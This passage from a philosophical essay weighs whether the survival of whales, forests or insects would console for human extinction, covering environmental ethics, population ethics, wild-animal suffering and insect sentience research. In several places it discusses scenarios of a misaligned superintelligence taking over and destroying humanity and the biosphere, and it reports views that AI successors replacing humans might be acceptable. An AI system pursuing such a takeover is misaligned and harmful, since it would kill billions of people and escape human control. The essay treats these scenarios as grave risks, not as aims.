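| Sentient animals (Singer) | High, if their lives are good | Depends on whether insects feel | None |

The first row has the strangest implication. Almost all organisms are microbes, so if we added up equal worths, a world of bacteria would be nearly as good as the present one. Hardly anyone who says that nature will carry on means this. A follower of Taylor could reply that the worth of organisms, like the dignity of people, shouldn't be added up, but then it is hard to explain why more survivors would be a greater consolation.

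Rolston's view fits ordinary reactions better. He thought that bacteria and plants have some value and that sentience adds further kinds. The whale world therefore has kinds of value that the microbial world lacks, and the world of cockroaches and grass comes in between. Singer's view makes the contrast between these worlds sharpest, but it also allows the whale world to be worse than nothing if most wild animals have miserable lives.

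A pandemic that killed only people would leave the whales and forests. A very severe nuclear war might leave something closer to cockroaches and grass. A misaligned superintelligence that kept expanding would probably leave microbes at most, which most of these theories would rank as the least valuable of the three outcomes. Someone who thinks nature has a 1 per cent chance of outliving us after such a takeover has reason, on average, for only a hundredth of the comfort that its certain survival would give.

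### Softening the loss and outweighing it

Some people think the survival of nature would make human extinction slightly less terrible, while others think the world would be better off without us. A little algebra shows how far apart these views are. Let *H* be the value that human extinction destroys, including humanity's future, *N* the value nature would have if we survived, and *N*′ the value it would have without us. Human-only extinction then changes the total value of the world by

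*N*′ − *N* − *H*,

and biosphere loss changes it by −*N* − *H*. The difference between the two outcomes is *N*′. To accept the milder view, a person only has to believe that *N*′ is greater than zero. They could think it was a billionth of *H* and still be right that the survival of other species made the outcome less bad.

Anyone who thinks human extinction would be an improvement must believe that nature's gain from our absence would outweigh everything good about humanity, now and in the future. Taylor's "Good riddance!" passage supports only the claim that nature would gain.

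The Voluntary Human Extinction Movement, whose motto is "May we live long and die out", goes further and wants people to stop having children so that the biosphere can "return to good health". Its founder, Les Knight, grants that humans have achieved a great deal but thinks we do the Earth more harm than good (Buckley, 2022, *Earth Now Has 8 Billion Humans. This Man Wishes There Were None*). In the movement's first newsletter, *These EXIT Times*, Knight (1991) predicted that as our numbers fell, wildlife would return, wilderness would expand and human life would become more valuable because it was rarer. He called this choosing "a better life for all".

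That "all" includes the last generations of humans, who would live out their lives with more room and resources, and nobody would die early. *H* would consist mainly of the lives that never began and what those people would have done, and a supporter might not count that as much of a loss. An AI catastrophe would also kill more than eight billion people who wanted to live, so it could still horrify someone who had joined the movement.

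Knight's hopes for wildlife also depend on nothing taking our place. If a superintelligence covered the land with factories, *N*′ could be close to zero, and the result would be a disaster for nature by the movement's own reasoning.

Even if nothing took our place, nature might gain less from our extinction than the movement's supporters expect. Tomasik estimates that humanity has reduced the number of wild animals only slightly. The gain looks larger to someone who cares about species, since Kaiho expects a sizeable share of land vertebrate species to die out even without a nuclear war. But people could prevent many of those extinctions by changing how they farm, fish and use land. If they did, *N* would rise and nature would gain less from our disappearance.

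### A value in nature or a vice in the man

The last man is an unpleasant character, and that may be why his behaviour seems wrong. Peterson and Sandin (2013), in *The last man argument revisited*, examine this possibility. As Kaarlaakso explains, they set out the argument for nature's value in four steps:

1. It is wrong for the last man to destroy nature deliberately.
2. Nothing else makes it wrong.
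3. If it is wrong to destroy something deliberately, and nothing else makes it wrong, that thing has value beyond its usefulness.
4. So something in nature has value beyond its usefulness.

Peterson and Sandin accept the third step but doubt the second. Routley said nothing about the last man's character or motives, so readers may be condemning the man for cruelty or spite. His acts could then be wrong even if the trees were worthless.

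Routley's case of the last people is a partial answer, because they destroy nature for good reasons and many readers still think they act badly. Peterson and Sandin reply that this judgement weakens when the motive is easier to accept. But that is true of most harmful acts, including those that harm people. A good motive can make us blame someone less without making us think that what they destroyed was worthless.

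They also vary the story in ways that they think shouldn't matter. People seem less troubled if nature is about to be destroyed anyway, or if it is on another planet. The point about time is weak. A forest with a year left has much less to lose than one with a million years, so someone who believes in nature's value should expect a weaker reaction. The point about distance is better, but people also tend to care less about distant strangers, and few of us conclude that the strangers have no value. The effect of distance may show only that our reactions are a poor guide to how much something is worth. Kaarlaakso adds that only a broader study could establish that people's reactions vary in this way.

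A simpler test is to take the man out of the story. Suppose the last human dies peacefully, and a century later an asteroid kills everything else. Nobody has shown any vice, so a person who still thinks something bad has happened must think the loss itself is bad. This is the judgement that matters for the consolation claim. It is probably less vivid than the judgement about the last man, so Peterson and Sandin may be right that his character partly explains why the original example is persuasive.

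Some people will feel nothing about the asteroid. Don Mannison, an early critic from the University of Queensland, asked what anyone could say to a person who didn't share Routley's intuition. A survey showing that most people agreed with Routley would not prove him right. The objection is fair, but it also applies to many other moral beliefs, including the belief that human extinction would be bad.

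### Whether value needs a valuer

Mannison also held that "a world sans valuers is eo ipso a world sans values". If only humans can value things, nothing that happens after our extinction could be good or bad, and the whales' survival would be no consolation.

In *Against the Inevitability of Human Chauvinism*, Routley and Routley argue that defining value as value to humans doesn't settle whether nature has value without them. They say that people don't ordinarily use the word so narrowly, and that anyone may reject a definition that assumes the disputed conclusion.

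Rolston replies that humans aren't the only beings that value things. A mother free-tailed bat finds her way out of Bracken Cave in Texas in total darkness, catches 500 to 1,000 insects an hour, and returns to find and nurse her own pup. Rolston thinks it absurd to deny that she values the insects and the pup. This seems right, at least for animals that can feel, so a world of whales and forests would still contain many beings that value things.

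He goes further and says that sunlight is good for a tree, so the tree has value of its own even though it feels nothing. This is more doubtful, because oil is also good for an engine, and nobody thinks engines matter for their own sake. Rolston would answer that a tree, unlike an engine, grows, repairs its own wounds and defends its own life. He and Singer disagree mainly about whether that is enough to give the tree value of its own, and the answer determines whether a world without animals could have any value.

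Robert Elliot suggested in 1978 that value might depend on valuers who live at another time. If Routley wanted forests of mountain ash, an Australian tree, to exist in 2078, that desire could give them value even if nobody was alive to see them. Lamb agrees that anyone who thinks value comes from valuers must say something like this to condemn the last man. Otherwise, once he was dead, the ruined landscape would be no worse than a living one.

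Elliot's suggestion suits the consolation claim well, because the people who take comfort in nature's survival are alive and care about it now. Its weakness is that the value of the surviving world would depend on what people happened to like. Routley objected that the fate of the blue whale should not depend on what people "see on television". The last man's wish for everything to die might also count.

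### Species that would have died out anyway

Rolston raises another objection in *Duties to Endangered Species*. About 98 per cent of the species that have ever lived are extinct, and other species have replaced them. If extinction is a normal part of nature, why should we care about it? IAI's article puts the figure at 99.9 per cent, but adds that extinction is inevitable while its timing is not. Every person will die too, but it still matters whether they die today or in fifty years.

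Callicott notes that no creature capable of moral choice caused the earlier mass extinctions. This explains why it can be wrong for people to wipe out a species when it was not wrong for an asteroid to do so. But it doesn't show whether the loss is bad, and consolation depends on how bad the outcome is, regardless of its cause.

The turnover of species does limit what a person can take comfort in. Most of today's whale species would probably die out within a few million years even if nothing unusual happened to them, while the Earth may remain fit for complex life for hundreds of millions. Someone who loves whales in particular could therefore take comfort in only a small part of that time, but someone who agrees with Rolston could take comfort that the living world would keep producing new species, whichever ones they were.

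Over such long periods, it would matter less whether whales had survived or only cockroaches. Biodiversity tends to recover from mass extinctions within millions of years, so the descendants of insects and grasses might become as varied as the species we know. A world of microbes would be much less likely to recover, because life on Earth took roughly three billion years to get from microbes to animals, and the planet probably won't stay habitable for that long.

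## The view that surviving species are little consolation

Someone can agree that whales and forests have intrinsic value and still take almost no comfort in their survival, if they think that *N*′, the value nature would have without us, is tiny compared with *H*, the value that human extinction destroys. Writers who hold this view disagree about what makes *H* so large. Some point to the deaths, and others to the lost future, the human projects that would come to nothing, or the loss of the only creatures known to be able to understand the world.

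### Eight billion deaths

Torres (2025), in *Four Key Concepts in Existential Health Care Ethics*, distinguishes going extinct, which happens to people, from being extinct, which is the condition of the world afterwards. If an AI caused human extinction, more than eight billion people would die, most of them decades early. The survival of other species is part of the later condition, so it can't give those people back any of the years they lost, and it would be little consolation for their deaths.

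The deaths can't fully explain why human extinction would be so bad, though. As Mogensen points out in *Philosophical Considerations Relevant to Valuing Continued Human Survival*, billions of people will die even if humanity survives, many of them horribly and before their time. The main difference seems to be that other people will outlive them. Most of the philosophical dispute is about why that matters.

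### The future that would be lost

In the closing section of *Reasons and Persons* (1984), the philosopher Derek Parfit compared three outcomes: peace, a nuclear war that kills 99 per cent of the world's population, and a nuclear war that kills everyone (Effective Altruism Forum, *Derek Parfit*). He expected most people to see the greater difference between peace and the first war, but he thought it was between the two wars.

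A war that killed 99% of today's population would kill about 7.9 billion people, and a war that killed everyone would kill only 80 million more. But survivors of the first war might rebuild, and later generations would then still be born. Bostrom's lowest estimate of that future is 10¹⁶ lives, more than a million times the first war's death toll. By the same estimate, cutting the risk of extinction by a millionth of one percentage point would be worth 100 million lives on average. Bostrom therefore argues that even small reductions in existential risk have enormous expected value, and Ord makes a similar case in *The Precipice*. Surviving animals can make up for this loss only if their descendants build a civilisation.

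The comparison assumes that humanity would recover fully from the smaller war. Alexandrie and Eden accept Parfit's ethics but question that assumption in *Is extinction risk mitigation uniquely cost effective*. Suppose the smaller war permanently lowered the population by a fraction *s*. It would prevent 10¹⁶ × *s* future lives, and extinction would prevent the remaining 10¹⁶ × (1 − *s*). If *s* were 1 per cent, the smaller war would prevent over 10,000 times as many lives as it ended, and if *s* were more than a half, Parfit's ranking would reverse. This is a good objection to treating extinction as uniquely important, but it doesn't support the consolation claim, because it makes the smaller war worse without making extinction less bad.

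A more damaging possibility is that the future would not be worth having. The philosopher Toby Handfield thinks that impartial reasons to prolong our species will probably become reasons to end it at some point. He expects the strongest reasons to continue to come from the attachments and projects of the last few generations. If he is right, *H* is smaller than Bostrom's estimate suggests, but an AI catastrophe this century could still come long before the impartial reasons change.

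### Whether the unborn can lose anything

If humanity dies out, the people who are never born will not exist to regret it. *What's wrong with human extinction?* (Finneron-Burns, 2017) considers four reasons why extinction might be wrong: it would prevent people from being born, end rational life and civilisation, cause existing people pain or death, and traumatise them psychologically. Finneron-Burns accepts only the last two.

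This follows from contractualism, the theory that an act is wrong if it breaks a principle that nobody could reasonably reject. The grounds for rejecting a principle must come from its effects on some individual. Someone who never exists has no such grounds, and civilisation isn't an individual. On this view, an AI company that caused everyone's death would still do a terrible wrong, but the size of the lost future would not add to it.

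Some principles imply that it would not be worse if there were no people, because there would be nobody for whom it was worse. Parfit (2017) calls principles of this kind "deeply mistaken", though not obviously so. He thought that having no people would probably be very much worse, given what our successors could achieve over the next million or billion years.

*On the Wrongness of Human Extinction* (Beard and Kaczmarek, 2020) uses another of Parfit's ideas to argue that contractualists could count future people. Coming into existence can be good for a person even though it isn't *better* for them than never existing. Future people might therefore have some claim to be born, though it need not be as strong as a living person's claim to a benefit. Even if each claim counted for only a millionth as much, the claims of 10¹⁶ future people would outweigh those of the eight billion people alive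 now. But that requires adding up different people's claims, which contractualists usually refuse to do.

A person who dismisses the loss of future people because they would never exist to miss out can't take comfort in the happy lives of future whales without explaining the difference. Nearly all the whales that would benefit from a long future without humans don't exist yet either. The person could still be glad for the whales alive today, or value whale species rather than individual whales.

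### Projects, traditions and humanity itself

The philosopher Samuel Scheffler argued that people rely on humanity's future much more than they realise. Boston Review's *Death and the Afterlife* discusses his lectures on this, in which "afterlife" means the lives of other people after one's own death. In one of his examples, you live out your natural life, but an asteroid destroys the Earth thirty days after you die. In another, people become infertile, so nobody dies early but humanity ends within a lifetime.

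Scheffler expected people in these situations to lose motivation. A cancer researcher might see little point in starting work that would take 50 years to produce a treatment, and a novelist might stop writing for readers who would never be born. Knowing that we ourselves will die rarely makes us give up our work. Scheffler concluded that in some ways the survival of people we will never meet matters more to us than our own.

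Scheffler's infertility example also tests the consolation claim, although he didn't design it to, because it leaves every other species alive. If people would still lose heart, the survival of whales and forests is evidently not enough to restore the point of what they were doing. Most of that work, such as developing a cancer drug or writing a novel, is done for people. Edwin Pister's work to save the Devil's Hole pupfish is an exception, because it would keep its point for as long as the fish survived without help.

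Scheffler was guessing how people would react, and some might enjoy the time they had left. Another difficulty for his argument is that humanity will eventually die out anyway. If all our work needed later generations to give it a point, the last generation's work would be pointless, and so, it seems, would the work of every generation before it. The natural reply is that a drug can be worth inventing if it helps people for a thousand years, even though it won't help them forever. A sudden AI takeover would give nobody time to lose heart, but it would still leave work such as developing the drug unfinished.

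Kaczmarek and Beard argue in *Human Extinction and Our Obligations to the Past* that causing human extinction would wrong people who gave up their lives or livelihoods for posterity, by making their sacrifices less worthwhile. Trisel (2004) describes a related argument in *Human Extinction and the Value of Our Efforts*, that people want others to appreciate what they leave behind and would not be satisfied if it just sat on a desolate planet. If other species survived, the planet wouldn't be desolate, but none of them would appreciate works such as paintings.

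Frick (2017), in *On the survival of humanity*, suggests that humanity itself has *final value*, meaning that it is worth preserving for its own sake, and that trying to keep it going is the right response to that value. This reason for preserving humanity doesn't depend on people's projects or on adding up happy lives. Rolston says something similar about endangered species. Anyone who thinks it would be a loss if tigers died out, even if leopards took over their range, should easily see why gorillas can't replace us.

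But Frick's reason may weaken the consolation claim less than it seems to. If a species can have final value, millions of them presumably do, and human-only extinction would destroy just one. Anyone arguing that the survivors make up for little of the loss would also need to explain why humanity is worth so much more than a species of beetle.

### Understanding, and what apes would leave out

The usual explanation is that humans can understand the world, judge it and try to make it better. One version is Ord's view that only humans are known to respond to moral reasons. The philosopher Owen Clifton explains why happiness alone seems inadequate to account for why extinction would be bad. Losing a utopian future would be terrible and losing a dystopian one would not, yet a large enough dystopia could contain more total happiness. Clifton asks whether the value of rational activity is the explanation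 instead.

Great apes are the best test of how much of this could survive in other species. Chimpanzees make tools, learn techniques from each other and often make peace after a fight. They probably understand a good deal about their own forest. But as far as anyone knows, no chimpanzee has wondered whether life there could be better for the monkeys that chimpanzees eat. The table shows how far the survival of great apes would reduce each loss.

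| What human extinction would destroy | Would surviving apes reduce the loss? | Does the loss depend on people not yet born? |
|---|---|---|
| The lives of people alive now | No | No |
| The lives of future people | Only if apes' descendants built a civilisation | Yes |
| The point of human projects, and human traditions | No, except for projects such as saving apes | Partly, since many projects need later people |
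| Humanity as a thing of final value | No | Not on Frick's view |
| The ability to understand, judge and improve the world | Slightly | Not directly, though the loss may be bad for nobody |

So doubts about the unborn remove the largest number from the argument, but apes still wouldn't replace anything else in the table. A strict contractualist would also set aside the last two rows, leaving mainly the deaths and distress of the living, which no surviving animal could undo.

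If understanding were all that mattered, an AI would be a much better candidate than an ape, and some people in the industry do regard machine successors as a consolation. Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, has asked whether it would be so bad if AIs killed us all and humans were not "the final form of intelligent life in the universe". According to the New York Times, the Google co-founder Larry Page called Elon Musk a "specieist" for favouring humans over digital life. Yudkowsky and Soares answer both in *Why don't you care about the values of any entities*, saying that they care about minds of every kind, including minds that run on computer chips and share none of our values, and that they want humanity to build superintelligence some day. But they think a superintelligence built in a hurry might not be conscious, and that even a conscious one probably wouldn't want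 to fill the universe with flourishing minds. It would also kill any young alien civilisations it reached. In Soares's parable, the AI fills galaxies with elaborate puppet shows that nobody watches. Their answer depends on this forecast, so someone who expected a conscious and happy AI could still find some consolation in it, but would have to weigh that against eight billion killings, which Yudkowsky and Soares call a grotesque tragedy in its own right.

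### Humanity as the biosphere's protector

A person who cares only about other species might still have a reason to want humans to survive. Nothing else on Earth can deflect an asteroid or do anything about the brightening Sun, so our extinction could shorten the future of life as a whole.

Humans have made a small start on deflecting asteroids. In 2022, NASA crashed a spacecraft into Dimorphos, a rock about 160 metres across, and shortened its orbit around a larger asteroid by roughly half an hour. The asteroid that killed the dinosaurs was more than 60 times as wide, so deflecting one like it would take far more force or many more years of warning.

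The Sun is a slower problem, brightening by about 10 per cent every billion years. Blocking 9 per cent of the sunlight would offset a billion years of brightening, and shades in space could do this if they covered at least 12 million square kilometres, an area somewhat larger than Europe. If humans or their descendants kept adding shades, complex life might last for most of the Sun's remaining five billion years, instead of the 500 million that Ord estimates.

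Suppose that humans are now causing a mass extinction, and that biodiversity needs five million years to recover. Human protection would add 4.5 billion years to life's future on Earth, which is 900 times as long as the recovery. On this crude count, humanity would do the living world more good than harm if it had more than a one in 900 chance of becoming its protector.

The count understates the harm people could do, because it treats the damage as a single event. People might keep taking land and driving out other species for as long as they existed. If they kept biodiversity a fifth below its natural level for the next 500 million years, the loss would equal 100 million years of full diversity. The protected years would also be worth a fifth less, so the chance of protection would have to be about 3 per cent to offset the harm.

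The human record makes it hard to say whether the real chance is higher. People hunted several kinds of whale almost to extinction and then mostly stopped, which shows how much harm we do but also that we can change. *Arguments for Why Preventing Human Extinction is Wrong*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, makes the pessimistic case that civilisation has already done immense harm to nature and probably won't stop soon. It also suggests that future humans could build missiles that travel close to the speed of light and could destroy whole planets, including Earth and others that might have life.

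Humans are also the only species that might build a misaligned superintelligence. If one destroyed the biosphere next century, life would lose 500 million years it might have had without us. So the argument is strongest if humanity has already survived its most dangerous period.

Humans may not be the only possible protectors of other species. Another technological species might evolve in time to build the sunshades, and an AI that had killed us but valued forests could build them sooner. An AI that ignored the Earth would let the Sun overheat it. If a pandemic or a nuclear war killed us instead, the survival of other species would again depend on luck, as it did before we evolved.

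### How people judge extinction

Schubert, Caviola and Faber (2019), in *The Psychology of Existential Risk*, tested whether the public agrees with Parfit. They first asked 183 Americans whether human extinction would be bad, and 78 per cent said yes. Those who expected a better future tended to think extinction would be worse, with a correlation of 0.51.

In the main studies, participants ranked three outcomes: no catastrophe, a catastrophe that immediately kills 80 per cent of the world's population, and one that kills 100 per cent. Schubert and colleagues replaced Parfit's 99 per cent with 80 to make recovery more plausible, and left out his references to "peace" and "nuclear war". In the basic British version, 83 per cent of participants ranked no catastrophe best and extinction worst. Participants who gave this ranking then said which step was worse, from nobody dying to 80 per cent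 dying or from 80 per cent to everyone. Those who chose the second step found extinction *uniquely bad*.

The researchers assigned people at random to different versions of the question:

- In the zebra version, the catastrophes killed 80 or 100 per cent of the world's zebras instead of its people.
- In the sterilisation version, they left 80 or 100 per cent of people unable to have children.
- The reminder version asked people to consider long-term consequences, and pointed out that humanity could recover from anything short of extinction.
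- The utopia version promised that humanity, if it survived, would have a very long future better than today "in every conceivable way".

The samples were 1,251 British adults, 855 American adults, 196 Oxford students and 71 people who considered reducing existential risk the most important cause. The last two groups saw only the basic and utopia versions. The table shows what share of the people who gave the expected ranking found extinction uniquely bad.

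| Version | British adults | American adults | Oxford students | People focused on existential risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basic | 23% | 19% | 37% | 86% |
| Zebras | 44% | 35% | – | – |
| Sterilisation | 47% | 29% | – | – |
| Reminder | 50% | 39% | – | – |
| Utopia | 77% | 67% | 77% | 95% |

Parfit was right about what most people think. The basic result makes sense if participants were counting deaths, since the first step kills four times as many people as the second. Schubert and colleagues conclude that people feel strongly for the victims and neglect the long-term consequences unless something draws attention to them. The sterilisation result is weaker evidence for this than the others, because in the American sample it was not statistically significantly different from the result for the basic version.

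In both countries, the promise of utopia raised the figures by about 27 points more than the reminder did. Some of that difference may be because the utopia version also mentioned that extinction would destroy all human knowledge and culture. People who did better on a test of resisting tempting wrong answers were somewhat more likely to find extinction uniquely bad. This fits the idea that reflection moves people towards Parfit's view, but doesn't prove it.

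In the zebra version, nearly twice as many people found extinction uniquely bad as in the human version. Schubert and colleagues had predicted this because they thought people focus less on immediate harm when it happens to animals. The result suggests that many people value zebras largely as a species but humans largely as individuals. For such people, the survival of every other species would preserve something they care about, but it would not help the individual people whose deaths upset them most.

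Later research has repeated only the simplest question, whether human extinction would be bad. *Lay beliefs about the badness, likelihood, and importance of human extinction* (Coleman, Caviola and colleagues, 2026) found that 69 and 66 per cent of people in two American samples, and 70 per cent in a Chinese one, thought extinction within about a century would be bad. Between 6 and 9 per cent thought it would be good. The figures for "bad" are lower than the earlier 78 per cent, perhaps because people could now also answer "neither good nor bad", as 21 to 27 per cent did.

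Coleman and colleagues gave Americans a list of possible reasons why extinction would be bad. The most popular were the loss of all human progress, a failure of our duty to protect future generations, and the pain of those who died. So people do care about the long term when a questionnaire mentions it, as the reminder version had suggested. Nobody seems to have published a repeat of the 80 per cent comparison or the zebra version, and neither team asked whether human extinction would be less bad if other species survived.

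## The view that survival could be bad for the animals themselves

People who take comfort in whales outliving us usually assume that a whale's life is good for the whale. If most wild animals suffer more than they enjoy, that assumption is wrong for nature as a whole, and the value of nature without us (*N*′) would be negative for anyone who judges a world by how its inhabitants feel. On that view, the survival of other species would make human extinction worse, and biosphere loss would be less bad than the extinction of humans alone.

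Someone who values species for their own sake, as Rolston did, could accept all this and still be glad that tigers survived. But they would have to weigh the species' value against the misery of individual animals. The amount of misery depends on how animals live and die, and on which of them can feel anything.

### Many births and early deaths

Many animals have far more young than can survive. If a pair of sea turtles has 500 young and the population stays steady, about 498 die before they can breed. Most turtles therefore live very briefly, and predators eat many of them.

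In *Towards Welfare Biology* (1995), the economist Yew-Kwang Ng proposed a science of how well animals' lives go. He argued that we should expect the average wild animal to experience more suffering than enjoyment, and offered both an intuitive argument from early deaths and a mathematical proof.

The proof treats feelings as incentives that use up an animal's resources. Animals enjoy breeding successfully and suffer when they fail. A bigger gap between the two feelings makes an animal try harder, so natural selection should widen the gap as far as the animal's resources allow. Suppose that *n* animals fail for each one that succeeds, that enjoyment uses *C*ₑ of a successful animal's resources, and that suffering uses *C*ₛ of an unsuccessful one's. The average amount used per animal is then (*C*ₑ + *nC*ₛ)/(*n* + 1), which cannot exceed some limit *M*.

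When failure is common, painful failure uses more biological resources in total because more animals feel the pain. Selection should therefore make the suffering from each failure milder than the enjoyment from each success. Ng thought total suffering would still exceed total enjoyment, but Groff and Ng (2019) found a mistake in that step in *Does suffering dominate enjoyment in the animal kingdom?*. Once they corrected it, the model allowed either suffering or enjoyment to be greater.

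In their illustration, the strength of a feeling is ln(*αC* + 1), where *C* is its cost and *α* measures how strong a feeling a given cost produces. Each animal that succeeds enjoys ln[(*αM* + 1)(*n* + 1)/2], and each that fails suffers ln[(*αM* + 1)(*n* + 1)/(2*n*)]. The table gives the average animal's enjoyment minus its suffering under these formulas, for animals with weaker feelings (*αM* = 1) and stronger ones (*αM* = 2).

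| Failures per success | Balance if *αM* = 1 | Balance if *αM* = 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | +0.10 | −0.04 |
| 10 | +0.13 | −0.20 |
| 100 | +0.04 | −0.36 |

In the last row with *αM* = 1, each failure suffers only 0.01, so a hundred of them suffer 1.0 in total, while the one success enjoys 4.6. Doubling *αM* raises the enjoyment to 5.0 but the suffering to 42. More failures can make the balance better or worse, and stronger feelings make it worse. Nobody has measured *αM* for any animal, so we can't use the model to determine which column a turtle belongs in.

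In *How Much Do Wild Animals Suffer?*, Groff suspects that the 1995 proof influenced many people who never read it, because later writers cited it or cited others who had. He stresses that suffering may still predominate in nature, and that the correction shows only that it does not have to. A reader also questioned whether failure to breed is a good measure of a bad life, since a low-ranking animal might never mate and still live long and fairly well.

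### Hunger, parasites and ordinary pleasures

The corrected model suggests that evolution might have toned down suffering that is nearly unavoidable, but Lukas Gloor argues in *Don't overupdate on evolutionary cost-balancing arguments* (2026) that this works for few animals. It may be true of adult mayflies, which live for a day or two and gain little from keeping a leg uninjured. But a baby turtle that escapes the birds may live for another 50 to 80 years and will need its flippers the whole time. Evolution cannot switch pain on only after the dangerous period is over, so the hatchlings that die probably feel pain too.

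Gloor also points out that hunger and fear work differently from the pain of an injury. An animal that got used to being hungry would stop looking for food, so hunger has to keep hurting however common it is. Parasites that a host can't remove can weaken it for months. Old animals get painful joints, and evolution hardly acts on this because the animals have already bred. Animals have no equally common way to get stuck in bliss, since a blissful animal would probably neglect to eat or mate.

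He also argues, following Michael St Jules, that because animals are adapted to particular conditions, a sudden change is more likely to make their lives worse than better. The generations that lived through a nuclear winter, for example, would presumably suffer more than animals do now. The extra suffering would fade as the survivors' descendants adapted, so the argument has little bearing on the millions of years afterwards.

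The philosophers Heather Browning and Walter Veit argue that wild animals may often have much better lives than writers on wild animal suffering assume, and that until scientists can measure welfare in the wild, both sides are relying on intuition. Animals spend much of their time resting, feeding or looking after their young, and there is no obvious reason to think they find these things unpleasant. Many of those that die earliest are eggs and tiny larvae, which may feel nothing.

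It also matters whether one counts lives or time. If the 498 turtles that die young live for a week on average, they are alive for about nine and a half years in total, while the two that survive might live for 50 years each. Those two would then account for about 91 per cent of the total time lived, even though more than 99 per cent of the turtles die young. If the survivors' years are mostly pleasant, they might outweigh many brief, painful deaths. Counting time would favour insects less, because the adults of many species live only for weeks.

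Tomasik would not accept that trade. In a comment under Groff's post, he agreed that the mathematical models are weak evidence and said he would rather watch animals and read about their lives. But he thinks that no amount of pleasure for some animals can outweigh unbearable suffering in others, so for him it is obvious that suffering dominates in nature. He added that most of the disagreement is about values, not facts. His standard is very demanding, since it would also condemn any human society in which a single person suffered unbearably, however happy everyone else was.

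### Whether a cockroach can suffer

Insects are the most likely survivors of many disasters, and if they feel nothing, their lives can be neither good nor bad for them. Almost all animals can detect damage and pull away from it, an unconscious process that biologists call nociception. *Is it time for insect researchers to consider their subjects' welfare?* (Crump, Gibbons and colleagues, 2023) distinguishes nociception from pain, which is an unpleasant experience. Because other animals can't report pain as humans can, researchers have to look for indirect signs of it.

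The philosopher Jonathan Birch and his colleagues set out eight such signs in 2021, in work on crabs, octopuses and their relatives. ScienceAlert's *Crickets Respond to Injuries in a Way That Suggests They Feel Pain* explains them in plain terms:

1. The animal has nerve cells that detect harm.
2. It has brain regions that combine information from different senses.
3. Nerves connect the harm detectors to those regions.
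4. Painkillers change how it responds to harm.
5. It weighs harm against reward, for instance by putting up with more heat to get better food.
6. It tends or guards an injury.
7. It learns to avoid things that came with harm.
8. It seeks out painkillers when injured.

*Can insects feel pain?* (Gibbons, Crump and colleagues, 2022) checked six groups of insects against this list. Adult cockroaches and termites, which belong to the same group, met six of the eight criteria, and so did adult flies and mosquitoes. The paper calls this strong evidence for pain. Most of the other adults met three or four, and beetles met fewer.

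Barrett, Chittka and colleagues note in a summary of the review that crabs and lobsters had met only five criteria when the United Kingdom legally recognised them as sentient. They also found no good evidence that any insect failed a criterion. When an insect did not meet one, it was usually because nobody had done the research.

Meeting six of the eight criteria doesn't mean a 75 per cent chance of pain, because the criteria aren't equally important and an animal could in principle meet all of them without feeling anything. Most of the evidence for each group also comes from one or two species, so it tells us less about the forest cockroaches that are most likely to outlive us. Young cockroaches, which account for most of the early deaths, met only three or four criteria.

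Nematodes might survive almost anything, but the best-studied species seems to fail the second criterion. It has 302 nerve cells, and researchers have mapped all the connections between them. Barrett said in a discussion of the review that it probably lacks what the criterion requires, and that the finding isn't just a gap in the research. If other nematodes are like it, the worms deep in South African gold mines probably have no welfare.

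Newer studies have mostly strengthened the case for insects. *Noxious stimulation induces self-protective behavior in bumblebees* (2024) added a fifth criterion for bees, ants and wasps. In 2026, researchers at the University of Sydney touched one antenna of each of 80 house crickets with a probe heated to 65°C. According to Down To Earth's *370 billion crickets are farmed for food every year*, the crickets were more than twice as likely to groom that antenna as when the probe was cold or never touched them, and they groomed it for about four times as long. The grooming tapered off over several minutes, as rubbing a burned hand does. The people scoring the films did not know which crickets had felt the hot probe.

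A lasting change in behaviour is harder to dismiss as a reflex. *Chronic pain-like responses revealed by allodynia and hyperalgesia in the ant* (Vorjans, Barrett and Czaczkes, 2026) reports that four days after researchers cut off the end of one leg, black garden ants started to speed up on a warming plate at 36°C, while uninjured ants did so only at 38°C. In people, an injury can similarly make mild heat painful. But ants with a burned foot sped up only at 40°C, so the results are mixed.

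*Cockroaches as an Emerging Invertebrate Model in Bioscience Research* (2026) describes an experiment in which Madagascar hissing cockroaches lifted their legs, tried to escape and sometimes hissed when heated. Gabapentin, a drug that relieves pain in vertebrates, changed these responses. But according to the review, whether cockroaches have a subjective experience of pain "remains unresolved". On the eighth criterion, *Behavioural Indicators of Pain and Suffering in Arthropods* (2023) found no evidence that any insect or crustacean prefers food or places that come with a painkiller.

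Scientists increasingly treat the possibility as serious. Nearly 600 academics have signed the New York Declaration on Animal Consciousness, agreeing that there is "at least a realistic possibility" that insects are sentient. Veit (2026), in *Breaking News*, reports that he and 125 others wrote to British ministers that November, asking for a regular process to decide when such evidence should change the law. A realistic possibility could still be fairly small. Luke Muehlhauser, who wrote a long report on consciousness in animals, put the probability that fruit flies are conscious at between 10 and 25 per cent, though that was before most of this research.

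### Insects against farm animals

Even a small chance matters, because there are so many insects. A common estimate is 10¹⁸ alive at any time. People raise and slaughter about 75 billion land animals a year, most of them chickens that live for only weeks. Even if all 75 billion were alive at once, there would be about 13 million insects for each.

Human extinction would end all farming and would probably also let insect numbers rise. If people have reduced the number of insects by about 10 per cent, roughly 10¹⁷ more would eventually be alive without us. The table converts numbers of insects into equivalent numbers of farm animals, assuming that one insect's suffering counts for some fraction of one farm animal's. The fraction covers both the chance that insects feel anything and how much they feel if they do.

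| Weight of one insect | All insects alive now | Extra insects without humans |
|---|---|---|
| Zero | 0 | 0 |
| One billionth | 1 billion | 100 million |
| One millionth | 1 trillion | 100 billion |
| One thousandth | 1,000 trillion | 100 trillion |

The extra insects outweigh 75 billion farm animals if each insect's weight is more than about 0.75 millionths of a farm animal's. Someone who gives insects a one in ten chance of sentience, and thinks a sentient insect would suffer a thousandth as much as a chicken, would give each insect a weight of one in 10,000. The extra insects would then count for as much as 10 trillion farm animals, about 130 times the 75 billion that were no longer farmed.

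If insects feel nothing, the end of farming is probably the larger effect, and human extinction looks good for animals. If insects suffer even slightly and their lives are bad on balance, the extra insects make extinction look very bad. If their lives are good, extinction looks better than it would based on the end of farming alone. Farmed insects hardly change this, because people farm about 370 billion crickets a year and the 10¹⁷ extra insects are 270,000 times as many.

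Some people object to adding up different individuals' pain, because a vast number of tiny pains can then outweigh a smaller number of terrible ones. *Human extinction's impact on non-human animals remains largely underexplored*, a 2025 forum post, mentions painism, which rejects such sums and holds that what matters is how bad things are for those who suffer most. The worst-off animals may well be in factory farms and laboratories, which would disappear with us, though the post warns that people may underestimate how intense suffering in the wild can be.

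### Humanity's effect on insect numbers

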